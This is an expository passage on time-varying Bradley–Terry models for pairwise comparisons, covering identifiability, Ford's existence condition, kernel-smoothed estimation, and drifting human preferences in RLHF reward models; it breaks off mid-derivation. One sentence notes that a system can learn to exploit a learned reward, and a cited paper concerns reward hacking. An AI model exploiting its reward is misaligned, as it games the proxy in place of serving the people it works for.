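# Time-varying Bradley–Terry models: estimating drifting rewards from pairwise comparisons

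## The Bradley–Terry model with scores that change over time

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model for data in which each observation records which of two items won. The items may be chess players, or two chatbot answers to the same question, where the winner is the answer a person preferred. The model gives each item a hidden score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Statisticians mostly use the model to estimate the scores from recorded wins and losses.

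In the original model, the scores never change. That is reasonable for a weekend tournament, but much less so for ten years of league football or for human judgments that a company has gathered over several years. The time-varying, or *dynamic*, model lets the scores change between comparisons. Each score then becomes a curve over time, and the comparisons from any single moment usually determine very little of it.

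### One comparison, then many

Write $\beta_i$ for the score of item $i$, which can be any real number. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma(\beta_i-\beta_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. With a difference of 1, the item with the higher score wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 73\%$; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. If $p$ is the probability that one item beats another, its score minus the other's is the log-odds of a win, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities, so researchers fix the level by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero. Many papers instead use positive strengths $\pi_i=e^{\beta_i}$ and write the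 probability that $i$ beats $j$ as $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty arguments that lead to this formula. One of the simplest, from a 1955 paper by Good, assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If $i$ is a 2-to-1 favourite against $j$, and $j$ is a 3-to-1 favourite against $k$, then $i$ must be a 6-to-1 favourite against $k$. The main alternative, Thurstone's model, uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function, and in practice the two fits are usually very close.

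The multiplication rule excludes some real patterns. No set of scores can reproduce rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. But the rule leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, while the model has only $n-1$ free parameters. For 32 teams, that is 31 unknowns instead of 496.

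To estimate the scores from $M$ comparisons, let $w_m$ be the winner and $l_m$ the loser of comparison $m$. If the outcomes are independent once the scores are given, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\beta)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\sigma\big(\beta_{w_m}-\beta_{l_m}\big),$$

and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes this sum largest. It is ordinary logistic regression on differences. A comparison between $i$ and $j$ supplies one row of data with $+1$ in the column for $i$, $-1$ in the column for $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and the regression coefficients are the scores. With two items and 73 wins in 100 meetings, the estimated difference is $\log(73/27)\approx 0.99$. With more items there is no such closed formula, but at the maximum every item's expected number of wins under the fitted scores equals the number it actually won.

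Whether the likelihood has a maximum depends on which items have been compared and which won. The comparison graph has one node per item and an edge between any two items that have been compared. If the graph is disconnected, scores in different pieces are not comparable. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives the example of two taste studies of beverages, which analysts can combine only if at least one drink appears in both. A connected graph is not enough, because an item that won every comparison gets an infinite score, since raising its score always raises the likelihood. Ford showed in 1957 that a maximum exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two non-empty groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

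### Adding the date

The dynamic model keeps the formula and lets the scores depend on time. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, write it as

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}(t)}{1-p_{ij}(t)}=\beta_i(t)-\beta_j(t),$$

where $p_{ij}(t)$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at time $t$. Every record now needs a date as well as a winner and a loser. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) uses the same model with positive strengths that sum to one at every moment.

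A model with constant scores can give the wrong win probabilities when the true scores drift. Suppose team $i$'s score minus team $j$'s falls steadily from $+1$ to $-1$ over a season, and the teams meet at evenly spaced dates. Team $i$ should win about half of the meetings, so a fit with constant scores puts the difference near zero. The fitted model therefore gives team $i$ about a 50% chance of winning all season, which is correct at midseason, but the true chance is 73% at the start and 27% at the end.

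Scores of this kind rank a fixed list. They have nothing to offer about an item that has never taken part in a comparison, which rules them out for judging the text of a language model, since almost every response is new. The remedy is to replace the separate scores by a reward function $r(x,a,t)$, which takes a prompt $x$, a response $a$ and a time $t$ and returns a score. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, state the dynamic model in this form:

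$$P(a\succ a'\mid x,t)=\sigma\big(r(x,a,t)-r(x,a',t)\big),$$

where $a\succ a'$ means that a person prefers $a$ to $a'$. In the simplest version the reward is linear, $r(x,a,t)=\phi(x,a)^{\top}\theta_t$. Here $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response, and $\theta_t$ holds the weight that people give to each feature at time $t$. Only the weights drift. A response that nobody has judged still has features, and so it still has a score.

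Fang and colleagues tabulate two datasets that illustrate this contrast. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, supplied 136,000 comparisons among 53 models. Each model appears in roughly 5,100 of them on average, which is enough to estimate a separate score for each model. HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,000 comparisons over 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears once. Its comparison graph splits into small disconnected pieces, one per prompt. Separate scores for each response are unworkable there, but a shared reward function can still be estimated because the comparisons in every piece inform the same parameters.

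### Reward models and the missing date

Reward functions of this sort are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF developers collect human preferences between pairs of outputs, fit a reward model to them, and then train the system to produce outputs with high reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the Bradley–Terry formula to short film clips of an agent's behaviour, and compared the reward difference between two clips to the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, paid labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs each time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Engineers take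 a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response, run both the chosen response $a_c$ and the rejected response $a_r$ through it, and adjust the parameters to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_c)-r(x,a_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. This is once more, in the phrase of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "logistic regression on reward differences". Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. No date enters, so the loss would be exactly the same if someone shuffled the years in which the judgments were made.

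That omission does no harm while preferences stay the same. But suppose ten people judged the same pair of responses. The seven who answered some years ago preferred $a$, and the three who answered recently preferred $a'$. A reward model flexible enough to fit this pair will score $a$ higher by $\log(7/3)\approx 0.85$, which means a 70% preference for the response that people now reject. The recent answers look like mistakes or, as Son and colleagues put it more generally, changes in preference appear as label noise under a stationary loss. The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

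Such a shift could be hard to spot because human judgments are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a moderate drift could pass for ordinary disagreement. *Controllable AI* (2026) gives two ways a learned reward can fail as a stand-in for the true objective. The reward can become stale, or the system can learn to exploit it. Even so, Lambert reports that most preference tuning still relies on the plain Bradley–Terry model.

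### Why separate fits fail

Cutting the data into periods and fitting the ordinary model to each one is an obvious way to handle changing scores that can work very badly. For example, Bong and colleagues analysed five seasons of American professional football, from 2011 to 2015, in which 32 teams each played 16 games per season. One round of the season therefore has only 16 games, and each team plays once.

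A single round gives 16 results, which are too few to determine the 31 unknowns. Its comparison graph consists of 16 disconnected pairs, so the teams cannot be ranked overall. Within each pair, one team has won the only game, so the estimated difference between their scores is infinite.

Merging two rounds gives 32 games, the fewest that can satisfy Ford's condition with 32 teams. They satisfy it only if the results form a single cycle in which each team beats the next. Each team then has one win and one loss, and their fitted scores are all equal. A full season has 256 games and will normally satisfy the condition, but merging all of them assumes that no team got better or worse between September and the end of the year.

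Even with far more data per period, fitting each period separately can give finite but inaccurate estimates. Bong and colleagues simulated 50 teams over 50 time points, with every pair meeting once at each point, which makes 1,225 games per period. The separate fits usually existed, but they placed teams 3.75 positions away from their true rank on average. An estimator that also used games from neighbouring periods reduced this error to 2.29 positions. The simulated scores changed smoothly, as the method was designed to assume, so the size of the improvement may not be typical.

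### Four ways to license borrowing

To estimate this month's scores from last month's games, an analyst needs a reason to think the two months are similar, and the literature contains four such reasons.

The most direct assumption is **smooth change**. Bong and colleagues assume that each win probability changes by at most $L|s-t|$ between times $s$ and $t$, for some constant $L$. If no probability can change by more than 2 percentage points a week, the win probability in a game four weeks ago was within 8 percentage points of today's, so that game is still informative. The assumption fails when a probability changes suddenly, for example because a star player is injured.

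Another approach treats the scores as a **random process**. In the simplest case every score takes a small random step each period,

$$\beta_i(t+1)=\beta_i(t)+\varepsilon_i(t),\qquad \varepsilon_i(t)\sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

so that the typical gap between a score now and the same score $k$ periods ago is $\tau\sqrt{k}$. With weekly steps of standard deviation 0.1, a score from 25 weeks back is typically off by about 0.5. This is a stronger commitment than smoothness, since it specifies a whole probability distribution for the movement. In return the analyst gets a statement of uncertainty along with each estimate.

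If the scores change through **rare jumps**, they stay constant between a few unknown dates and differ on either side of each date. Within one of these constant periods, old comparisons are as informative as recent ones, but comparisons from before the last jump can be misleading about the current scores. The main difficulty is then finding the dates of the jumps.

The fourth assumption concerns only the **total amount of change**. For the linear reward above, Son and colleagues require

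$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert_2\le B_T,$$

where $T$ is the present and $B_T$, the variation budget, caps the distance that the weights travel in all. The path may use up this budget evenly or in a single step. In one of their simulations eight weights turn gradually from $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ to $(0,1,0,1,\dots)$ over 33 steps, a journey of length 3.14; a sudden jump between the same endpoints would have length 2.83. A budget of 3.2 covers both. The assumption is attractive for human preferences, where Son and colleagues expect change to come from new information, a different mix of respondents or cultural trends, and nobody has a good model of the timing. It is not free, however. Their analysis takes $B_T$ as known and needs a minimum number of comparisons at every time step.

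### Where the model came from

Ernst Zermelo devised the static model to rate chess players and called the hidden scores *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Most authors date his paper to 1929, though Hamilton and colleagues give 1928. Little work followed it, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952.

Models with scores that change over time appeared in the 1990s, largely through work on sport. Mark Glickman's 1993 Harvard thesis studied time-varying paired comparisons. In 1994, Fahrmeir and Tutz published a state-space version, in which hidden scores change randomly over time and generate the results. Glickman and Stern built a state-space model of American football scores in 1998. In 2020, Bong and colleagues proposed a nonparametric method, which assumes no fixed formula for the score curves and has error bounds that hold even when the Bradley–Terry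 model only approximates the truth.

The dynamic model reached language-model training last. Son and colleagues describe their 2024 work as the first to use it there for preferences that vary over time. Their method gives older judgments exponentially less weight. Sports statisticians had already tried something similar. Cattelan cites a 2011 study in which McHale and Morton gave old tennis matches less weight when predicting new ones.

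## What dated comparisons can and cannot identify

Pooling comparisons from several dates can make up for a shortage of data, but no amount of data can answer some questions about the scores, because different answers imply exactly the same win probabilities. A quantity is *identified* if those probabilities determine its value. In the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, comparisons can identify differences between scores but not the scores themselves.

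### Adding the same amount to every score

In the static model, adding one constant to every score makes no difference. In the dynamic model, the constant can even vary from date to date. For any function of time $c(t)$ and each pair of items,

$$\big(\beta_i(t)+c(t)\big)-\big(\beta_j(t)+c(t)\big)=\beta_i(t)-\beta_j(t),$$

so every win probability stays the same at every date, and so does the likelihood of any record of wins and losses. Assuming that the scores change smoothly does not help. If $c(t)$ is smooth, the shifted curves are as smooth as the original ones.

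If comparisons at time $t$ link all the items, a common shift $c(t)$ is the only ambiguity in the scores. If two sets of scores give the same probability for every pair compared at time $t$, they also give the same difference for each of those pairs, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing. Adding these differences along a chain of pairs gives the same difference for any two items the chain connects, so the two sets can differ only by a constant. If the comparison graph at time $t$ is disconnected, each connected component has its own unknown shift. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, compare the scores to voltages in an electrical network, where raising every voltage equally leaves the currents unchanged. For this reason, they measure an estimator's error on pairwise differences.

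A reward function leaves even more open, since people normally compare responses to the same prompt. Adding $c(x,t)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ changes no probability:

$$\big(r(x,a,t)+c(x,t)\big)-\big(r(x,a',t)+c(x,t)\big)=r(x,a,t)-r(x,a',t).$$

The zero level of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out for the static model. In the dynamic model it is also arbitrary for each date, so a response whose fitted reward rises from 1.2 in January to 1.9 in June has not necessarily become more popular.

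*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit comparisons equally well even with infinite data, and studies when this matters for later uses of the reward. A developer picking the best of several responses to one prompt needs only the differences in reward, which the shift $c(x,t)$ does not change. But comparisons within each date cannot show whether a chatbot's responses got better over the year, because that depends on the level of the reward.

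### What a plotted rise means

Suppose items A, B and C start with equal scores, and A then gains 1 on each of the others. A now beats B or C 73% of the time, while B and C still split their meetings evenly. Three common conventions give three different sets of new scores:

| Convention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to zero | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| B fixed at zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed at zero | 0 | −1 | −1 |

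All three sets of scores start from (0, 0, 0) and imply the same probabilities throughout. Depending on the convention, a graph of the scores would show A rising and the others falling, A rising alone, or the others falling while A stays level. All three graphs are correct, but a reader could easily take the first as evidence that B and C got worse. Under the sum-to-zero convention, a rise means that an item gained on the average of the listed items, while with B fixed, it means that the item gained on B.

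The average also depends on which items are on the list. Suppose we add a new item D with a score 2 above B's. The sum-to-zero scores of A, B, C and D become 0.25, −0.75, −0.75 and 1.25. A's score has dropped from 0.67 to 0.25, although its chances of beating B and C have not changed.

Another convention makes the positive strengths sum to one. In the original example, A's strength then rises from 0.33 to 0.58 and each of the others falls from 0.33 to 0.21, so A's log-strength rises by 0.55, compared with 0.67 when the log-strengths sum to zero. Son and colleagues use a zero-sum constraint on the parameters in their analysis of non-stationary DPO.

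The convention also affects the error bars. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that the sum-to-zero constraint minimises the total variance of the estimated scores, and warns that a badly chosen reference item can add its uncertainty to every other score. For example, suppose A and C have met 400 times, A and B only 16 times, and all three are about equally good. The standard error is about 0.1 for the difference between A and C and 0.5 for the difference between A and B. With B as the reference, the scores of A and C both have standard errors of about 0.5, even though their difference is estimated precisely. If the scores sum to zero instead, those two errors fall below 0.2 and B's is about 0.33. In a dynamic model, a reference item with few comparisons in March would make every other item's curve look uncertain that month.

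An analyst needs an item whose true score stays constant to interpret a rise in another item's score as an absolute improvement. A chess program running unchanged on the same hardware is a plausible choice. An unchanged piece of text is less safe because its score depends on the people judging it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may come to expect more as the models improve, and if this lowers every model's score by the same amount, an analyst cannot detect the change from their votes.

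An outside measurement can also fix the level. If A, B and C are sprinters, a stopwatch can show whether A got faster or the others got slower. If the analyst knows how to convert seconds into scores, timing one sprinter at each date is enough, because the comparisons give the other sprinters' scores relative to that one.

### Converging scores or noisier judges

The model so far assumes that judges are equally consistent at every date. If their consistency can change, the probability becomes

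$$P(i\text{ beats }j\text{ at time }t)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta_i(t)-\beta_j(t)}{\kappa(t)}\right),$$

where the *temperature* $\kappa(t)>0$ is high when choices are noisy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such a temperature to simulate noisy labelers, and notes that doubling it has the same effect as halving every reward difference. A pair that labelers got right 90% of the time then drops to 75%.

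Suppose A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, and that A's win rate later falls from 73% to 62% against B and from 88% to 73% against C. The scores may have moved closer together, to 1, 0.5 and 0, or they may have stayed the same while the judges became twice as noisy. An analyst cannot tell which happened. More comparisons would only measure the same win rates more precisely. Asking each judge the same question twice would not help either, because in the model, how often independent answers agree depends only on the win probability.

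Still, noise of this kind shrinks all score differences by the same factor. If the gap between A and B halved while the gap between B and C stayed the same, noisier judges alone could not explain it. At any one date, the data identify the order of the items and the ratio of one gap to another. They cannot identify how much of a uniform change in the gaps comes from the scores rather than from the noise.

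Software usually sets $\kappa(t)=1$, so every uniform change appears as a change in the scores. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns uniform changes to the temperature, for rewards that are weighted sums of known quality measures. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number changes no choice probability, so the weights are required to be non-negative and sum to one. If the log-odds coefficients on two measures fall from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5), the weights stay at (2/3, 1/3) and the temperature doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. With $\kappa(t)=1$, the same data would look like fading preferences rather than growing noise.

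Pairs with a known, constant difference could distinguish the two explanations. A team might mix in pairs where one response contains a plain arithmetic error, and keep using them for years. If accuracy on these pairs falls from 90% to 75%, the temperature has doubled, and the team can double all its fitted differences to compensate. This works only if noise affects these pairs and the ordinary pairs equally.

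Economists who estimate people's willingness to pay face the same problem. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains that if the coefficient on cost is fixed at −1, the other coefficients become valuations in money, and the estimated scale takes the place of the cost coefficient. But people's sensitivity to cost can vary while their overall consistency stays the same. Similarly, a feature of chatbot responses can anchor the scale only if people care about it equally at every date.

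### What response times add

The time a person takes to choose could also help separate strong preferences from noisy choices. The standard theory is the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence until it is enough for a decision. The evidence starts at zero and moves randomly with average speed $v$, the reward difference between the two options. The person chooses one option if the evidence reaches a boundary $b$, and the other if it reaches $-b$. (Psychologists call $v$ the drift rate, but it has nothing to do with drift over months or years.) Write $z=+1$ or $-1$ for the choice and $t$ for the response time. Then

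$$P(z=+1)=\sigma(2bv),\qquad E[z]=\tanh(bv),\qquad E[t]=\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

Without response times, this model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with log-odds $2bv$, so choices alone determine only the product $bv$. Dividing the average choice by the average response time gives the ratio $v/b$. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) bases its estimator on this ratio. If $v$ is not zero, the product and the ratio together determine both $v$ and $b$.

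Suppose $v=b=1$ at first, so the favourite wins 88% of the time and the average response takes 0.76 time units. Later the favourite wins only 73% of the time. This could mean that the preference has weakened to $v=0.5$, or that the judges have become hasty, with $b=0.5$. Both changes produce the same choice probabilities, but the average response time should rise to 0.92 units in the first case and fall to 0.23 in the second.

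Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times for a related purpose. They train a transformer to predict a new person's next choice from a few of that person's earlier choices, without retraining. Each type of person has a linear reward $\phi(x,a)^\top\theta$ with its own weights $\theta$. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer given choices but no response times can still have some error even with unlimited examples. The layer multiplies each choice by its feature difference, averages the products, and applies one fixed linear map to the average. That average is a nonlinear function of $\theta$, and in general no single linear map can recover $\theta$ from it for every person.

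Sun and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of binary choices, but the theorem supports a narrower conclusion. The obstacle in their proof is the linear map, not missing information. Ordinary logistic regression recovers $\theta$ from unlimited choices if the scale is fixed and the feature differences cover every direction.

The remedy is to use the ratio of average choice to average time, which is easy for a linear map to use because it is proportional to the reward difference. In experiments on simulated people unlike those in training, this raised accuracy from 78% to 89% for the one-layer model and from 69% to 88% for GPT-2, a small language model. For people like those in training, accuracy fell from 94% to 88% for the one-layer model and from 93% to 91% for GPT-2. On a dataset of 42 people choosing between risky food options, GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar people rose from 63%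 to 71% when it saw 16 earlier choices.

Response times identify the strength of a preference here, but not the common level, because a response time, like a choice, depends only on the difference between two rewards. The method also assumes that everyone of a given type has the same weights and that the boundaries are always at $\pm\tfrac12$. The second assumption matters for dated data. In the example above, the ratio doubles from 1 to 2 because the judges are hastier, so fixing the boundaries would make preferences appear to have doubled in strength.

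*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the boundary by averaging $e^{-\lambda t}$ over the response times. When $\lambda$ is large, this average depends almost entirely on the fastest responses, and how rare those are depends mainly on the boundary. The method works even when people's preferences differ and each person answers only once, but everyone must have the same boundary. If boundaries differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one. The paper suggests estimating a separate boundary for each observed group, such as the users of one interface. Calendar periods could also serve as groups.

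Response times do not remove all of the ambiguity. Researchers often take the speed $v$ to be proportional to the difference in utility, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes. If tired judges take in evidence half as fast, the constant of proportionality halves, and both the choices and the times look just as they would if the difference in utility had halved. Reading time also complicates matters, because long responses take longer to compare. Echenique and colleagues correct for a constant delay but leave random delays to future work. They also note that the standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times.

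### When a finite estimate exists

Identification concerns what unlimited data would determine. Whether a finite set of comparisons gives a finite estimate that is unique up to a common shift depends on Ford's 1957 condition. This condition is easiest to check on a directed graph with an arrow from $i$ to $j$ whenever $i$ has beaten $j$. It holds exactly when the graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every item to every other.

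Bong and colleagues extend the condition to time-weighted data. To estimate the scores at time $t$, they give each game a weight, set by a function called a kernel, that shrinks as the game's date gets further from $t$. The bandwidth $h$ controls how fast it shrinks. Let $\tilde X_{ij}(t)$ be the total weight of $i$'s wins over $j$, and $q_{ij}(t)$ its share of the weight of all games. The estimate minimises

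$$\sum_{i\neq j} q_{ij}(t)\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}\big)$$

over scores that sum to zero. It exists and is unique if the graph with an arrow wherever $\tilde X_{ij}(t)>0$ is strongly connected. Suppose A beats B in week 1, B beats C in week 5 and C beats A in week 9. No single week allows an estimate, but the three games together form a cycle, so weights that reach all of them are enough.

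The proof has two parts. To show that an estimate exists, set all scores to zero, which makes the loss $\log 2$. Every term is non-negative, so any scores that do at least as well must keep each term at or below $\log 2$. Since $\log(1+e^u)$ is larger than $u$, this gives

$$\beta_j-\beta_i\le\frac{\log 2}{q_{ij}(t)}$$

whenever $i$ has beaten $j$. Strong connectivity provides a chain of such bounds in both directions between any two items. The search is therefore confined to a bounded region, where a continuous loss must reach its minimum.

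Uniqueness follows from the curvature of the loss. The curvature in any direction $u$ is a sum of terms $(u_i-u_j)^2$ with positive weights, one for each pair that has been compared. If the comparison graph is connected, this sum is zero only when all the $u_i$ are equal, and the sum-to-zero rule excludes that direction.

The condition is much easier to satisfy than Ford's condition at each date separately. Suppose each pair of $N$ teams meets at least $T$ times over the whole period, and every team always has at least a $p_{\min}$ chance of winning a game. Bong and colleagues show that the condition then fails with probability at most $4N\exp(-NTp_{\min}/2)$. With 50 teams, ten meetings per pair and a minimum chance of 5%, this bound is below 0.1%.

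An estimate can exist without being trustworthy. Many kernels, including the Gaussian, give positive weight to every game, however old. With such a kernel, $\tilde X_{ij}(t)$ is positive whenever $i$ has ever beaten $j$, so the existence condition holds either at every time or at none. If it holds, the method produces an estimate even for a month in which nobody played.

Kernel smoothing can give extreme estimates at dates far from any comparison. Suppose A beats B in week 0, B beats A in week 1, and they never meet again. At week 10, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of one week gives these games weights proportional to $e^{-50}$ and $e^{-40.5}$. The estimated score difference is the logarithm of their ratio, −9.5, so the fitted model gives A less than a 0.01% chance of winning, even though the only evidence is one win each, at least nine weeks old. The fit depends only on each game's share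 of the total weight, not on how small that total is. Plotting the total weight at each date alongside the fitted curves would show where they rest on little data. A kernel that drops to zero beyond a fixed distance of less than nine weeks would give no estimate at week 10, which is more informative here. Where data are plentiful, the usual concern is instead the bias from pooling games played when the players' underlying scores were different.

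Analysts can also guarantee a finite estimate, even for an undefeated team, by adding a penalty on large scores or a prior distribution, as Fang and colleagues describe. The size of that team's lead then depends heavily on the chosen penalty or prior.

### Which reward weights the comparisons determine

For a linear reward, each comparison at time $t$ depends on the weights only through $d^\top\theta_t$, where $d=\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a')$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. If some vector $u$ is perpendicular to every difference $d$ observed near time $t$, then

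$$d^\top(\theta_t+u)=d^\top\theta_t$$

for all of them, and the weights $\theta_t$ and $\theta_t+u$ fit equally well. The comparisons near $t$ identify only the part of $\theta_t$ that lies in the directions spanned by the observed differences. A feature that depends on the prompt alone always cancels, so its weight is never identified.

The data can also fail to identify some weights for only part of the time. Suppose a reward has weights on detail and politeness, and that in this month's pairs the more detailed response is always more polite by the same amount. Every $d$ is then a multiple of $(1,1)$, and this month's data determine only the sum of the two weights. People's weights might move from $(0.8, 0.2)$ to $(0.2, 0.8)$ without changing any choice probability in this month's data. An estimator that also uses last year's pairs, in which the two features varied separately, will tend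 to carry over last year's split, so its estimates may look precise but miss the change completely.

Shen and colleagues prove a Bayesian version of this result for their static model. Once the weights in the observed directions are known, the distribution of the rest is exactly the prior. They also note that $n$ comparisons can cover at most $n$ directions, and that more comparisons need not add new ones. Their system for summarising radiology reports uses 29 quality measures whose weights sum to one, so ten comparisons inform at most ten of the 28 free directions. In simulations with ten comparisons, their 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time, averaged over three tasks. But those simulations drew the true weights from the method's own prior. If preferences drift, last year's prior may no longer describe them, and no data would correct it in the unobserved directions.

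A finite estimate requires more than comparisons that cover every direction. Let $d_m$ now be the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison $m$. A finite, unique estimate exists exactly when no non-zero vector $u$ satisfies $u^\top d_m\ge 0$ for every comparison with positive weight at time $t$. If such a vector exists, moving the feature weights in its direction never lowers the likelihood. Ford's condition is the special case in which each item has its own feature and the scores sum to zero. Echenique and colleagues encountered this problem in real data with only two features, where some weighting may fit a person's choices perfectly. They add a penalty to keep the estimates finite.

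A neural reward model will score any response, including one that differs from those in the recent training pairs in ways that nobody judged. In that case the score is an extrapolation, and the model's accuracy on held-out pairs similar to the training pairs does not test it.

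## Bias and variance when comparisons from nearby times are pooled

If the scores changed between dates, an estimate that pools comparisons from those dates can look precise and still be badly wrong. Pooling over a shorter period reduces this bias but leaves fewer comparisons, so random outcomes affect the estimate more and its variance rises. For the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, it is possible to work out roughly how long the period should be and how much error remains.

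### How a static fit can reverse a ranking

Suppose A plays B only at time 1, and B plays C only at time 2. The true scores are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Time 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

A's reward is 1 higher than C's at both times, so A would beat C in 73% of games at either time. Only B's reward changes, falling between time 1 and time 2. A and B split their games evenly at time 1, and B wins only 27% of its games against C at time 2.

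A static fit gives B a single score, and it can match both observed win rates exactly by scoring A and B equally and C 1 higher. The fitted model then gives A a 27% chance of beating C instead of 73%. More games on the same schedule would only narrow the error bars around this reversed order. A check of the model's fit would not detect the error either, because the fitted scores match both win rates.

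The reversal requires an uneven schedule as well as drift. If all three pairs had played equally often at both times, the pooled fit would put A ahead of C by about 0.93, close to the truth. It would still show B and C almost level, although B started 1 above C and finished 1 below.

Something similar can happen on Chatbot Arena, whose operators retire models while the mix of prompts changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. The paper simulated the effect of retiring a model during such a shift, using 2,000 battles among four models whose strengths depended on the task. One model had a 90% chance of beating another on the first task and a 20% chance on the second. Battles came mostly from the first task at the start, then shifted towards the second. When one model left halfway through,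 the Bradley–Terry ranking of the four differed from the ranking when all of them stayed. The paper treats the ranking with all four present as the true one, but that ranking reflects the average mix of tasks over the whole history, which may differ from today's mix.

Pooling comparisons from nearby times adds no bias when score differences stay constant. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the stronger model's share of decisive votes between unchanged models on Chatbot Arena was flat in 2024.

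The benefit of letting scores vary over time differs between sports. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) predicted games from all earlier results, once with constant scores and once with time-varying scores. It measured accuracy by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result, averaged over games. A coin flip scores 0.693 when there are no ties. For professional basketball, with records from 1946 to 2018, constant scores achieved 0.692, barely better than a coin flip, while time-varying scores achieved 0.630. In tennis the loss fell from 0.581 to 0.552. In world football and chess, where ties are possible, the improvement was tiny, from 0.929 to 0.926 and from 1.030 to 1.026 respectively.

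Elo ratings, which change after every game, did worse than constant scores for those last two sports, at 0.950 and 1.035. A method that follows drift can therefore do worse than one that ignores it, especially if it reacts to chance results.

### Weighting games by their distance in time

The kernel estimator of Bong, Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo lies between a single pooled fit and a separate fit for each date. It weights each game by its closeness to time $t$ and fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the weighted wins. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $h$, a game at date $s$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-(s-t)^2/2h^2)$. Repeating the fit at successive values of $t$ gives the score curves.

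Suppose A lost to B in weeks 1 and 3 and beat B in weeks 5 and 7. With a bandwidth of two weeks, the estimate at week 7 gives these four comparisons weights of 0.01, 0.14, 0.61 and 1. A's wins have a total weight of 1.61 and its losses 0.15, so the estimated score difference is about $\log(1.61/0.15)\approx 2.4$, which gives A a 92% chance of winning. A's estimated chance is 50% at week 4 and 8% at week 1. A static fit would give 50% throughout.

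Four games are weak evidence for a 92% chance. Doubling the bandwidth to four weeks lowers the estimate at week 7 to 67%, because it gives the early defeats more weight. The four results don't show which bandwidth is better.

Karlé and Tyagi (2021), in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model*, point out that this procedure maximises the static likelihood on smoothed data, separately at each date, rather than the likelihood of the dynamic model. The score curves are smooth because neighbouring fits share most of their games.

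The order of the steps also matters. Bong, Li and Shrotriya note in *Efficient Estimation of Distribution-free dynamics in the Bradley-Terry Model* that fitting the scores at each date and then smoothing them would require Ford's existence condition to hold at every date.

### Learning error and tracking error

The estimate at time $t$ can be wrong because the outcomes are random and limited in number (*learning error*) and because some of them come from dates when the scores were different (*tracking error*). A wider window reduces learning error and increases tracking error.

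To find the best balance, let the whole period have length 1, and suppose that $N$ items play at $T$ evenly spaced dates, with every pair meeting once per date. A window of width $h$ covers about $Th$ dates. Each item plays $N-1$ games at each date, so roughly $NTh$ games bear on its score. The random error in an average of $n$ outcomes shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the largest of $N$ such errors exceeds a typical one by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log N}$. The learning error of the worst-estimated score is therefore of order

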